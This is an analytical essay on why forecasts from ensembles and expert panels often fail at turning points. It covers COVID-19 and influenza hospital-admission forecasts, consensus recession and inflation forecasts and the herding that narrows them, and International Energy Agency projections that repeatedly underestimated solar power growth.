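Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, ask why combining many models improved forecasts so little. The average error of the death ensemble's central forecast was 0.66 relative to the baseline, compared with 0.67 for the best single model, an improvement of about 1%.

Their toy example has 28 unbiased models, each only 5% better than the baseline, with unrelated errors. They mistakenly divide the relative error of 0.95 by 28 to get 0.03, a 97% improvement over the baseline. Averaging 28 independent errors divides their variance by 28 but their typical size only by the square root of 28, so the correct figure is about 0.18, an 82% improvement. Their point still holds, because 28 poor but independent models would have been far more accurate than the real ensemble.

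Dudley and Eisenberg measured how strongly the errors of each pair of real models were correlated, using case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2022. The average correlation was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average within groups was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. Grouping similar models inevitably raises the average somewhat, but many pairs had correlations above 0.95, which is close to having the same model twice.

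With a correlation of 0.60, the formula for partly shared errors implies that 28 equally good models are worth about 1.6 independent ones. The median relative error of the death models was 0.87. If every model had been that accurate, the formula would give the ensemble a relative error of

$$0.87 \times \sqrt{0.6 + \frac{0.4}{28}} \approx 0.68$$

The actual figure was 0.66. The match is partly luck, since the correlation comes from case forecasts, the models were not equally good, and the Hub used a median rather than an average. Still, errors correlated about this strongly are enough to explain why the ensemble wasn't much better.

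Dudley and Eisenberg blame incentives and a narrow choice of methods. Modellers tune each model to minimise its own error, and ensemble builders often give more weight to models with low error. Neither practice rewards a model for being wrong at different times from the rest. Most teams also used one of a few approaches (equations for how infection spreads, statistical trends, or machine learning) and the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

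This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The part about ensemble builders can't explain the Hub's main ensemble, which weighted every model equally. Some of the correlation would also exist even if the teams had nothing in common. Suppose two teams using unrelated methods both forecast 1,000 cases, the best possible forecast given the information available. If a superspreading event then raises the number to 1,300, both forecasts are 300 too low. More diverse models could not have removed that error, so the toy example exaggerates what diversity could achieve.

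Unpredictable events can't fully explain the errors, however, because they would push every model's error in the same direction. Dudley and Eisenberg found that errors in different groups were much more weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively. They compared some pairs over different periods, which makes those figures less certain, but the models probably disagreed in some ways that the ensemble could have used better.

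### Rewarding models that add something

Dudley and Eisenberg want modellers to look for new data and new model structures. They also suggest changing what models are trained to optimise. A team could penalise its model for making the same errors as the existing ensemble, reward it for detecting turning points, or count an error more heavily if it would change a public health decision, such as how many hospital beds to prepare. Forecast hubs could publish how much each model improves the ensemble, alongside the model's own score. A model would still have to beat a simple baseline, since making different errors from the ensemble is not enough to make it useful.

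They propose that ensemble builders weight models by error correlation as well as accuracy, or combine similar models first and then combine the groups. In an invented example, nine models are exact copies, a tenth makes unrelated errors, and all ten are unbiased with an error variance of 1. A simple average of the ten has an expected squared error of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Averaging the nine copies first, and then averaging the result with the tenth, reduces it to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. But if the tenth model is poor, with an error variance of 4, grouping raises the expected squared error from 0.85 to 1.25.

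Nobody has yet shown that these changes would have improved the Hub's forecasts. The closest evidence concerns weights based on accuracy alone. For COVID-19 cases, Lopez and colleagues found that a weighted ensemble did no better than the simple median. For influenza, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tried six ways of weighting models by their accuracy over the previous two, four or six weeks. The best method reduced state-level error by 13% in 2022–23, 6% in 2023–24 and 4% in 2024–25, but it was not the same method in all three seasons, and nobody could have known in advance which to choose. Some methods did much worse than the simple median, including a weighted average that had more than three times its error at national level in 2022–23.

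These results fit the complaint that accuracy is the wrong thing to reward, though a short record makes any weights hard to estimate. Correlations between models would be even harder to estimate, because 28 models form 378 pairs, and teams join, leave and change their models during a season.

There is some evidence that new data help. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, added emergency department visits to its models of hospital admissions. According to Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation*, this improved the models' scores more than adding data on internet searches or wastewater did. But this result covers only one team's models, and if every team adds the same data, their errors could become more alike again.

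### Why a steady ensemble can add so little

The complaint about correlated errors rests on the ensemble's small gain over the best single model, about 1%. But people could identify that model only afterwards, so the case for using the ensemble rests on a comparison with the median model. The ensemble's relative error was 0.66, about a quarter lower than the median model's 0.87. A health department choosing a model in April 2020 would have done well to choose the ensemble.

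The ensemble is steady because taking the median mostly removes mistakes that only one team makes, such as misreading a backlog of reported deaths or being far too confident about one state. But when a new variant arrives and nearly every model extends the old trend, the median extends it too. Agreement among the models was therefore least informative at the turning points.

Picking a single influenza model is risky because the best one has changed from season to season. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, the best in 2022–23, had been slightly worse than the baseline the season before (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). The ensemble came second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. In 2023–24 it beat 27 of 28 models, and the one that beat it was again a different model (CDC, *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*). In 2024–25 yet another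 model had the best score, 128.6 against the ensemble's 140.8 (Delphi, *season summary 2025*).

### Influenza forecasts since the pandemic

CDC has organised influenza forecasting every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little influenza. Since 2021–22 the teams have forecast weekly hospital admissions, so recent seasons can be compared on the same quantity at the same lead times. Frutos and colleagues scored forecasts for the current week and the next three. The table gives their state-level results, with skill calculated from the two scores.

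| Season | Baseline's score | Ensemble's score | Ensemble's skill | Outcomes inside 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 85 | 62 | 27% | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 57 | 43 | 25% | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 125 | 75 | 40% | 91% |

The ensemble had both its largest error and its highest skill in 2024–25. The higher skill may reflect real progress, since the forecasts were also better calibrated in the last two seasons than in the first. But three seasons are a small sample, and the analysis of 2022–23 covers only part of the season. A no-change baseline also does badly when admissions change a lot, as they did in 2024–25, so a model that merely followed trends could have shown more skill that year without having improved.

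Mathis and colleagues' results also make it hard to tell whether the models were learning. The share that beat the baseline rose from six of 23 in 2021–22 to 12 of 18 in 2022–23, but the ensemble's worst failures came in the second season. Admissions rose early and steeply that season, and in the worst weeks the ensemble's 95% ranges contained only 29% of outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead, compared with lows of 75% and 62% the season before.

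*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that the ensemble was among the top forecasts in all ten seasons and that teams with more years of participation tended to be more accurate. This link was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may improve a team's forecasts, but weak teams may also be more likely to drop out, which would produce the same pattern even if no team improved.

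Turning points are still hard to forecast. The ensemble's 50% range missed both the rise in admissions in November 2023 and the decline in January 2024. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy fell again during rapid changes in the 2025–26 season. COVID-19 admissions may be even harder to forecast, because Delphi's forecasters have only a few seasons of data and the disease has a weaker seasonal pattern.

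The number of models keeps growing. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gives an ensemble forecast dated December 2, 2026, combining 53 forecasts from 43 groups. For the week ending December 19, less than three weeks away, it predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 admissions nationally. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom.

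## Recession forecasts: consensus before the turning point

Economic forecasters, like epidemic forecasters, mostly use the same data. Records of economic forecasts go back to the 1970s, long enough to check whether a panel's forecasts became more accurate as its members agreed more closely.

### What a consensus forecast is

In economics, a *consensus forecast* is the average of a panel's forecasts, however much its members disagree. Since 1976 the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators has surveyed about 50 US forecasters every month and published each one's numbers along with the average. The company Consensus Economics runs similar panels for many other countries.

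These are fixed-event forecasts. A panel usually starts forecasting a year's growth in gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output) in January of the year before. It revises the forecast monthly until the target year ends, and the spread between forecasts shrinks over that time. *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?* (Ferderer and Freedman, 2016) reports that the gap between the highest and lowest Blue Chip growth forecasts in 1977–93 averaged 4.4 percentage points 18 months before the end of the target year and 2.8 points 8 months before. The shorter lead time is enough to explain this narrowing.

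### The record on recessions

Loungani (2000), in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts*, examined consensus forecasts for 1989–98 and called the record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". A larger follow-up, *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), covered 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and counted 153 recessions, defined as years when output fell.

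| Date of the consensus forecast | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

The consensus rarely forecast a recession as early as April of the year before, but these forecasts were somewhat useful. Five of the 13 predicted recessions happened, or 38%, compared with a recession rate of 11.7% across all years. Forecasts of growth were almost useless for judging recession risk, because a recession still followed 11.4% of them.

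Official forecasts were no better. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) foresaw six of the 153 recessions by April of the year before, and its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the consensus. Two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide only as much information as about 1.05 independent forecasts, so the IMF's agreement with the private panels added little evidence. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Brigden, who found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

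Newer forecasts did better at equal lead times. By April of the recession year, consensus forecasts had predicted 36% of the 70 recessions in 1992–2007 and 71% of the 83 in 2008–14. However, 40 of those 83 were in 2009, and by that April the worldwide slump was obvious. Ahir and Loungani reported in VoxEU that forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions they counted in 2008–09 by September of the year before. The five recessions that An and colleagues say were predicted by April of the year before therefore probably came later, when output in countries such as Greece had already been falling for years. Sinclair (2020), in *Continuities and Discontinuities in Economic Forecasting*, concludes that forecasting methods have changed but recession forecasts have not improved.

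### Missing inflation, then expecting a recession that did not come

Forecasters also underestimate growth in years when it is unusually fast. An and colleagues found that the consensus forecast for those years was still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December.

In late 2021, three expert groups' median forecasts of US inflation for 2022 were within 0.4 percentage points of one another, and all were at least 2 points too low. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compares US Federal Reserve policymakers with two panels of private forecasters. Their median forecasts, excluding food and energy, were 2.7%, 2.5% and 2.3%. Actual inflation on that measure was 4.7%. For one of the private panels, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the average error of one-year-ahead forecasts rose from 0.34 points before the pandemic to 1.54.

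Ordinary households predicted inflation more accurately than professionals from the start of the pandemic until 2023. They began to expect higher inflation as soon as the pandemic arrived, while professionals lowered their forecasts. Before the pandemic, households had been clearly less accurate. Households usually expect more inflation than professionals do, which would have helped them during the pandemic years, but the Chicago Fed found that they still did better after accounting for this tendency.

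Policymakers were also slow to revise their forecasts. The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) shows that policymakers repeatedly lowered their inflation forecasts before the pandemic and repeatedly raised them from 2021, and that past revisions helped predict the remaining error. An and colleagues found the same pattern in growth forecasts. If the consensus for a year rose by 1 point between October and April, it typically rose by another 0.35 points by the next October. The pattern largely disappeared in recession years, when forecasters revised quickly but had started far too high.

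Forecasters have also made the opposite error, predicting a recession that didn't come. In 2022 most economists were convinced that the Federal Reserve's rapid interest-rate rises would cause one, according to Fortune (2023). *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed* (Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz, 2023) reports that the consensus put the odds at 65% for most of 2023, yet the economy kept growing. A 65% forecast should fail about a third of the time, so one such miss doesn't discredit it. The growth forecasts are harder to excuse, because forecasters had to raise them by about 2 percentage points over the year.

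By February 2024 only a quarter of business economists expected a recession that year, according to Wiseman's *Only 25% of business economists say the U.S. will have a recession* (2024). Growth forecasts for 2024 were still too low. The Blue Chip consensus had been 1.3%, but by the end of the year forecasters put actual growth at around 2.7%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024).

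### Better forecasters or calmer years?

The US economy became much steadier from about 1984, a change economists call the Great Moderation. *Forecast Errors Before and After the Great Moderation* (Gamber, Smith and Weiss, 2009) compares forecasts from before and after that date at fixed lead times of one to four quarters. The errors of both professional forecasters and Federal Reserve staff fell by about half, and the spread of professional growth forecasts fell by 45–50%.

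Those two facts do not establish that forecasting improved as it did in meteorology. Gamber and colleagues also ran a simple statistical model that predicted growth and inflation from their own past values, and its errors fell by 55–60%. Relative to that baseline, the forecasters had not improved at all. *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* goes further, finding that forecasters' advantage over naive methods has shrunk remarkably since the mid-1980s.

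Newer forecasts of next year's growth were more accurate while the economy stayed calm. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, found unusually small errors in US inflation forecasts from the mid-1990s to 2008. Errors then returned to their early-1990s level, even before the pandemic.

German forecasts have a similar history. In *Has the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, Heilemann and Stekler (2012) scored one-year-ahead forecasts from 1967 to 2010 by decade. Errors in growth forecasts fell considerably in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned to their 1970s level, partly because of the 2009 recession. Inflation forecasts kept more of their gains, though inflation had also become milder. In *Has Macroeconomic Forecasting Changed after the Great Recession?*, Fritsche, Döpke and Müller (2019)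 studied 14 German institutions and found only small differences in accuracy before and after that recession.

### The Blue Chip panel: closer together and less skilful

Ferderer and Freedman split the Blue Chip record in half and compared growth forecasts made 18 months before the end of the target year.

| | 1977–93 | 1994–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the panel's forecasts | 0.83 | 0.25 |
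| Average error of the consensus (points) | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Average error of assuming the previous year's growth (points) | 2.08 | 1.51 |
| Skill of the consensus | 46% | 16% |
| Years when growth fell outside the panel's whole range | 2 of 17 | 9 of 18 |

The spread of the forecasts fell by 70% while the error rose slightly. From 1997 to 2000, growth was higher every year than even the most optimistic panellist had predicted. In 2001, 2008 and 2009, it was lower than the most pessimistic had predicted. The forecasts for 2008 had the narrowest range in the record, 1.3 points.

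Averaging also reduced error by less than before, because fewer of the members' errors cancelled out. The squared error of the consensus rose from 46% of the average member's squared error in the earlier period to 71% in the later one.

The record covers only thirty-five years, and the rise in error was not statistically significant. The later period also included an unexpected surge in productivity and a financial crisis, either of which a more varied panel might also have failed to predict. Still, the record shows that the forecasts were not as accurate as their closer agreement suggested.

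### Wrong alone or wrong together

Ferderer and Freedman blame *herding*, meaning that forecasters copied one another's numbers or adopted one another's models. Clients and employers judge forecasters against their rivals, so an error can hurt a forecaster far more if those rivals didn't make it too.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a recession is 60% likely, but nobody else on the panel is predicting one. If she predicts a recession and it doesn't come, she loses 10 points of reputation. If she agrees with the panel and it does come, she loses only 2, because everyone missed it. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points if she predicts a recession and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if she doesn't. She should therefore agree with the panel until she is more than 83% sure, by which time the recession may have begun.

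Forecasters also have some incentives to depart from the consensus. One who stands out gets publicity if she is right, and Blue Chip's most accurate member used to win $5,000 and newspaper coverage. Ferderer and Freedman note that inflation reduced the prize's value and the coverage faded. Meanwhile, one prize-winning firm, Laurence H. Meyer & Associates, was giving clients a version of its model and encouraging them to start from the firm's forecast or the Blue Chip consensus. Ferderer and Freedman admit that much of this evidence is anecdotal.

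Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati devised a more direct test of herding. If a forecaster reports her honest median estimate, her forecast should be too high about half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. Suppose the consensus is 2% and she privately expects 3%. If she herds and publishes 2.5%, the outcome will be above her forecast more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes 3.5%, the outcome will usually be below it. The test averages the results for forecasts above and below the consensus, so the effect of a shock that makes everyone's forecasts too high largely cancels out.

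They applied it to stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings and found the opposite of herding, with analysts exaggerating their differences from the consensus, especially when they had little information. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann used the same test on forecasts of housing construction in several countries and got the same result. In Canada and the United States, more exaggeration went with lower accuracy.

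Other tests of stock analysts do find herding. *Do Analysts Herd?* reports that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it, as if investors discounted moves towards the consensus. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses brokerage mergers, which change the number of analysts following a company. In theory, more analysts narrow the spread of forecasts if each gains by resembling the others, and widen it if each gains by being different. The paper finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

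Bernhardt and his colleagues test for a gap between what forecasters publish and what they privately believe. Even a perfect test of this kind would not establish why panels miss recessions, because forecasters who share a mistaken belief can exaggerate their small differences and still all be wrong. An and colleagues lean towards this sort of explanation because forecasters miss booms as well as recessions, which suggests that their models rarely predict growth far from normal. But An and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out incentives or a reluctance to absorb news.

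### What the spread leaves out

Suppose two forecasters both assume that growth averages 2% and that half of any departure from the average disappears each year. One estimates current growth at 4%, the other at 3%. They forecast 3% and 2.5% for next year, and 2.25% and 2.125% for three years ahead, so the gap between them shrinks from half a point to an eighth of a point. But if independent shocks of the same size hit growth every year, the variance of the unavoidable error is 31% higher at three years than at one. The forecasters agree more at the longer horizon because both forecasts move toward the same assumed average. If the true average has changed, both will be wrong in the same direction.

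*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) derives a similar effect for forecasters with outdated information. As their information ages, their forecasts converge on the long-run average while true uncertainty rises.

Surveys that ask each forecaster for a range of possible outcomes make it possible to measure what is missing. If all the forecasters' probabilities are pooled, then

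$$\text{total variance} = \text{average individual variance} + \text{variance of the central forecasts}$$

The last term is the panel's spread. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when inflation is at the central bank's target, individual uncertainty makes up nine tenths of the total, leaving about a tenth for the spread.

Disagreement between forecasts is an even smaller share of their error when error is measured against actual outcomes. In Chudik and Martínez García's data for 1980–2019, the mean squared error of inflation forecasts was 1.63 for Federal Reserve staff, 1.58 for Blue Chip and 1.54 for the average of the two forecasts. The squared error of an average forecast equals the mean of the individual squared errors minus the spread (the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average). The spread was therefore about 0.065, or 4% of the average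 forecast's squared error.

### Whether disagreement gives a warning

*Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009) found that the spread of forecasts for output and related quantities widens by about 40% during recessions. The spread would have to widen before a recession to be useful as a warning.

In Ferderer and Freedman's data, wider disagreement among forecasters mostly went with larger errors for forecasts made up to 14 months ahead, though the link was usually weak. At 15 months or more, wider disagreement went with smaller errors. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) finds that disagreement among professional forecasters follows public measures of uncertainty, such as stock-market volatility, but doesn't indicate whether the consensus for growth is too high or too low.

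*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) shows another way agreement can mislead, using a group of AI systems that forecast asset prices. The systems' average error was 10.3 points when they disagreed least and 21.1 when they disagreed most, but the error of a no-change forecast also rose, from 9.9 to 21.2. The systems agreed more on prices that would move less, and they showed no more skill on those prices than on the others.

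In December 2024, Blue Chip's forecasts of US growth in 2025 were close together, with the ten highest averaging 2.5% and the ten lowest 1.9%. The St. Louis Fed warned that growth had landed between the top-ten and bottom-ten averages in only 44% of years since 1993. A year later Gascon (2025), in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*, judged the 2025 forecasts rather accurate so far, despite a spike in recession fears over tariffs that spring.

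For 2026, the panel was more divided at the same lead time. WBHM's *Attempting to predict the economy in 2026* reports that the ten highest growth forecasts averaged 2.5% and the ten lowest 1.2%, a gap more than twice as wide as the year before. It also mentions a lack of government statistics in the preceding months. The consensus forecast was still 1.9% growth. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters estimated a 24% chance that output would fall in the first quarter, according to the University of Central Florida's outlook (UCF, 2026).

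## Solar power forecasts: new editions, the same error

Solar capacity grew roughly exponentially for decades, but year after year forecasters predicted that growth was about to level off. Forecasters of epidemics and recessions mostly made the opposite mistake of missing real turning points.

The best-known record of solar forecasts is that of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* presents several scenarios for the world's energy system. Readers usually treat the New Policies Scenario, later renamed the Stated Policies Scenario, as the central case. It follows policies that governments have adopted or firmly developed.

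### Each edition started higher and stayed flat

The *Outlook* mostly gives total solar capacity for selected years, so readers must calculate yearly additions from the differences. The table shows the results for the central scenario in five editions. All figures are in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts).

| Edition | Added worldwide in the year of publication | Projected yearly additions to 2030 | Projected yearly additions, 2030–40 | Projected total in 2030 |
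|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55–60 (estimate for 2015) | 47 | 46 | 949 |
| 2020 | 141 | 133 | 165 | 2,019 |
| 2021 | 180 | 181 | 197 | 2,550 |
| 2022 | 232 | 228 | 255 | 3,020 |
| 2023 | 423 | about 440 | 480 | 4,699 |

In editions from 2020 on, the IEA's projection of average annual solar additions for the decade was within about 6% of what the world installed in the year of publication. Assuming that additions would stay at that year's level would have given nearly the same numbers, so the projections were hardly more accurate than that simple assumption.

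Older editions also underestimated solar growth. In 2010 the IEA projected 180 GW of solar capacity for 2024, a level the world reached in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The Energy Watch Group, a German-led organisation that has long criticised the IEA, calculated that the 2015 edition projected annual additions below their 2013 level until at least 2035. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the 2018 edition projected a decline in additions to 90 GW a year by 2035. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made the pattern famous with a chart comparing successive projections with actual additions, which Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* describes.

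Newer editions did come closer to the actual total for any given year. For 2025, the IEA projected 715 GW in the 2016 edition and 1,319 GW in the 2020 edition. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) puts the actual total at 2,953 GW. But the 2020 projection was made only five years ahead, compared with nine years for the 2016 projection.

The improvement disappears when the editions are compared at equal lead times. The 2016 edition's figure for 2020, four years ahead, was 481 GW, 38% below the actual 773 GW. The 2021 edition started from 739 GW in 2020, and adding 181 GW a year gives about 1,640 GW for 2025, also four years ahead, which was 44% too low.

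The difference between 38% and 44% may come from how capacity is counted. Jäger-Waldau counts the rated output of the panels, while energy modellers usually count the capacity of the grid connection, which is smaller. His figures for China's official target imply that the first is 1.4 times the second. Dividing the 2025 total by 1.4 would still leave about 2,100 GW, 60% more than the 2020 edition's figure.

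Other organisations' projections were similar to the IEA's. In 2020, the research firm BloombergNEF projected 1,534 GW for 2025, and a 2019 scenario from the International Renewable Energy Agency implied about 1,360 GW, even though it assumed ambitious climate policy. These two figures and the IEA's were within about 215 GW of one another, but the actual total was roughly twice as high. A 2017 scenario from LUT University in Finland, in which the world's electricity becomes entirely renewable, was closer, at 3,513 GW. However, that scenario described a goal, so its accuracy may be partly luck.

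### Why the models expected growth to stop

One cause is that modellers treated government policy as the main driver of solar power. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey compared three scenarios in the 2017 and 2018 editions. By 2040, annual installations were roughly twice as high in a scenario with more aggressive policies as in the central scenario. If policy alone drives growth, holding policy constant stops it. Koomey found this illogical because installations had been growing fast under the same policies that were held constant.

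A forecast of flat annual sales also leaves out falling costs. The cost of solar panels has historically dropped by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubled. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years. The total grows fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings, so at 20% per doubling the cost falls by 40%. Sales would stay flat only if buyers didn't respond to that drop.

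The assumed costs were also often out of date. In 2015, the Energy Watch Group complained that solar investment costs had already fallen to the levels the IEA assumed for 2025–40, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO*.

Modellers also impose limits directly. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) describes two common kinds in the large models that inform climate policy. A *floor cost* is the lowest cost the model allows a technology to reach, and a growth cap restricts how fast the technology can spread. Modellers use these limits because the models look for the cheapest energy system, often assuming perfect knowledge of the future, and would otherwise build solar faster than any real economy could.

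Nobody knows the right values, however, and the limits always lower the projected amount of solar. Actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. An error in a limit also compounds, since a model that projects too little solar construction also projects too little learning, which keeps the projected cost high and reduces construction further. When many modellers use similar limits, their forecasts share a bias that can't be detected from their agreement. Koomey recalls finding three layers of such limits on wind power in the US government's energy model in 1999. They held wind back even in scenarios with high carbon taxes.

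### The cost projections and what happened

Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections that nine modelling teams had produced for a comparison project. The average projection was that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

If costs had fallen at the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020. At 6% a year it would have cost $54, and at the actual rate it cost about $20. None of the 2,905 projected rates was even half the actual rate, though they came from only nine teams and so were far from independent.

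Way and colleagues forecast costs from past trends instead. They use Wright's law, under which each doubling of cumulative production $x$ reduces the cost $c$ by a fixed percentage. In simplified form, with a random shock each year, their model is

$$\log c_{t+1} = \log c_t - b\,(\log x_{t+1} - \log x_t) + \text{shock}$$

where $b$ measures how strongly cost responds to production. The forecaster estimates $b$ and the size of the shocks from a technology's own history. There are no floors.

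The shocks make it possible to state in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be. It is easiest to see in a simpler version, which Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied, where costs just follow a trend over time. Suppose the logarithm of cost falls by a steady amount each year plus an independent shock with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the forecaster has $m$ past yearly changes from which to estimate the trend. The typical error after $h$ years is

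$$\sigma\sqrt{h + \frac{h^2}{m}}$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with each year of the forecast. With ten years of data, the typical error 20 years ahead is about $7.7\sigma$, compared with $4.5\sigma$ if the trend were known exactly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) develops the corresponding method for Wright's law.

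The researchers tested these methods on historical data, forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead from a range of past dates. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, the errors were about as large as the formulas had predicted. This is a much better test than most long-range forecasters can offer. Still, many of the forecasts overlap, and people tend to keep long cost records for technologies that succeeded, so the test may make the methods look somewhat more reliable than they are.

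Backtests also let researchers choose a method after seeing which one worked, so a forecast published in advance is stronger evidence. Way and colleagues report that one published in 2010, which used a simple version of Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020, was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the large models at the time.

None of this would have predicted how much solar the world would build. When Way and colleagues tested their method on solar, wind and batteries, they supplied the amounts later installed and forecast only cost. Most outcomes fell within the 95% ranges. The IEA was forecasting the amount installed, which is harder, and its cost assumptions were only part of the reason it was wrong.

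### When extending the trend fails

Extending solar's past growth rate would not have worked well either. Way and colleagues estimate that solar energy grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years. Applying that rate to the 773 GW of 2020 gives almost 4,800 GW for 2025, which is about 1,800 GW too high. The IEA's 2020 figure was about 1,600 GW too low.

Extending trends works less well for nuclear power. In the 1970s, nuclear power was growing about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have grown recently, but then it levelled off and its costs rose, unlike solar's. A forecaster in the 1970s who extended nuclear's growth, or assumed that experience would make reactors cheaper, would have been badly wrong.

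Wright's law can describe nuclear power if forecasters fit it to nuclear's own costs, which gives a flat or rising trend. But they need enough cost history to tell whether a technology is the kind that gets cheaper. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies have not become cheaper after adjusting for inflation. Fossil fuel prices are about where they were 140 years ago, and capturing carbon dioxide is no cheaper after 50 years of commercial use.

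Growth trends are harder to extrapolate than cost trends because every technology eventually saturates. Successful technologies tend to follow an S-curve, with exponential growth that slows as the market fills. In the standard model, a technology of size $N$ with a ceiling $K$ grows at a rate of $r(1 - N/K)$. If $r$ is 40% and the world has 100 GW, growth is 39.2% with a ceiling of 5,000 GW and 39.9% with a ceiling of 50,000 GW. The ceilings differ tenfold, but nobody could detect the difference in growth in real data. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the usual ways of estimating these curves. The IEA was right that solar's growth would eventually slow, but it had no good way of knowing when.

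### Are the scenarios forecasts?

The IEA rejects the comparison, saying in the questions and answers for *World Energy Outlook 2020* that the *Outlook* "is not, and has never been, a forecast". The Stated Policies Scenario is meant to show where current plans lead, not to guess future policies. The agency attributes the gap between projected and actual solar power to policies that governments adopted later, above all in China after 2007.

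This is a fair point, though a limited one. Climate scientists make the same distinction when they judge a model by its response to greenhouse gases rather than by its assumed emissions. If governments kept strengthening their solar policies, a scenario that left out future policies would repeatedly be too low, even if its model were perfect.

But later policies can't explain the errors in the cost forecasts. The solar cost projections that Way and colleagues compared with actual costs came from the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technical progress, and they were still far too high. Even a scenario designed to reach net zero underestimated how much solar would be installed. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University, who studied every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, note in pv magazine that additions in the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario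 peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world added 697 GW in 2025 by Jäger-Waldau's count and 605 GW by the IEA's, so even the lower count was close to the peak projected for 2040.

Breyer has criticised the IEA since at least 2015 and favours a fully renewable energy system, so he is not a neutral judge. But his study found the IEA's projections of total energy demand largely accurate, which suggests the problem was specific to fast-growing technologies.

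The IEA also publishes medium-term reports that it does call forecasts. One from the mid-2010s put solar capacity in 2020 at 429.5 GW, according to Energy Watch Group's *IEA keeps assuming linear growth for renewable energy*. BloombergNEF expected 589 GW, and the trade association SolarPower Europe expected 606 GW. All three were too low, the IEA's by 44%. Calling the *Outlook* a set of scenarios therefore doesn't answer the criticism of the agency's forecasting.

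Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth, as forecasters later underestimated AI benchmark results. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected the world to install 124–157 GW in 2021. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024. The world installed about 180 GW in 2021. The growth was evidently hard to foresee, which partly excuses the IEA, but these forecasts also show that forecasters could make the same error without a rule against guessing future policy.

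### The editions of 2024 to 2026

In 2020 the IEA revised its assumptions about the cost of financing solar and wind projects, which considerably raised their projected growth, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*. By the 2024 edition, the projected growth was large enough that Carbon Brief headlined its article *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*.

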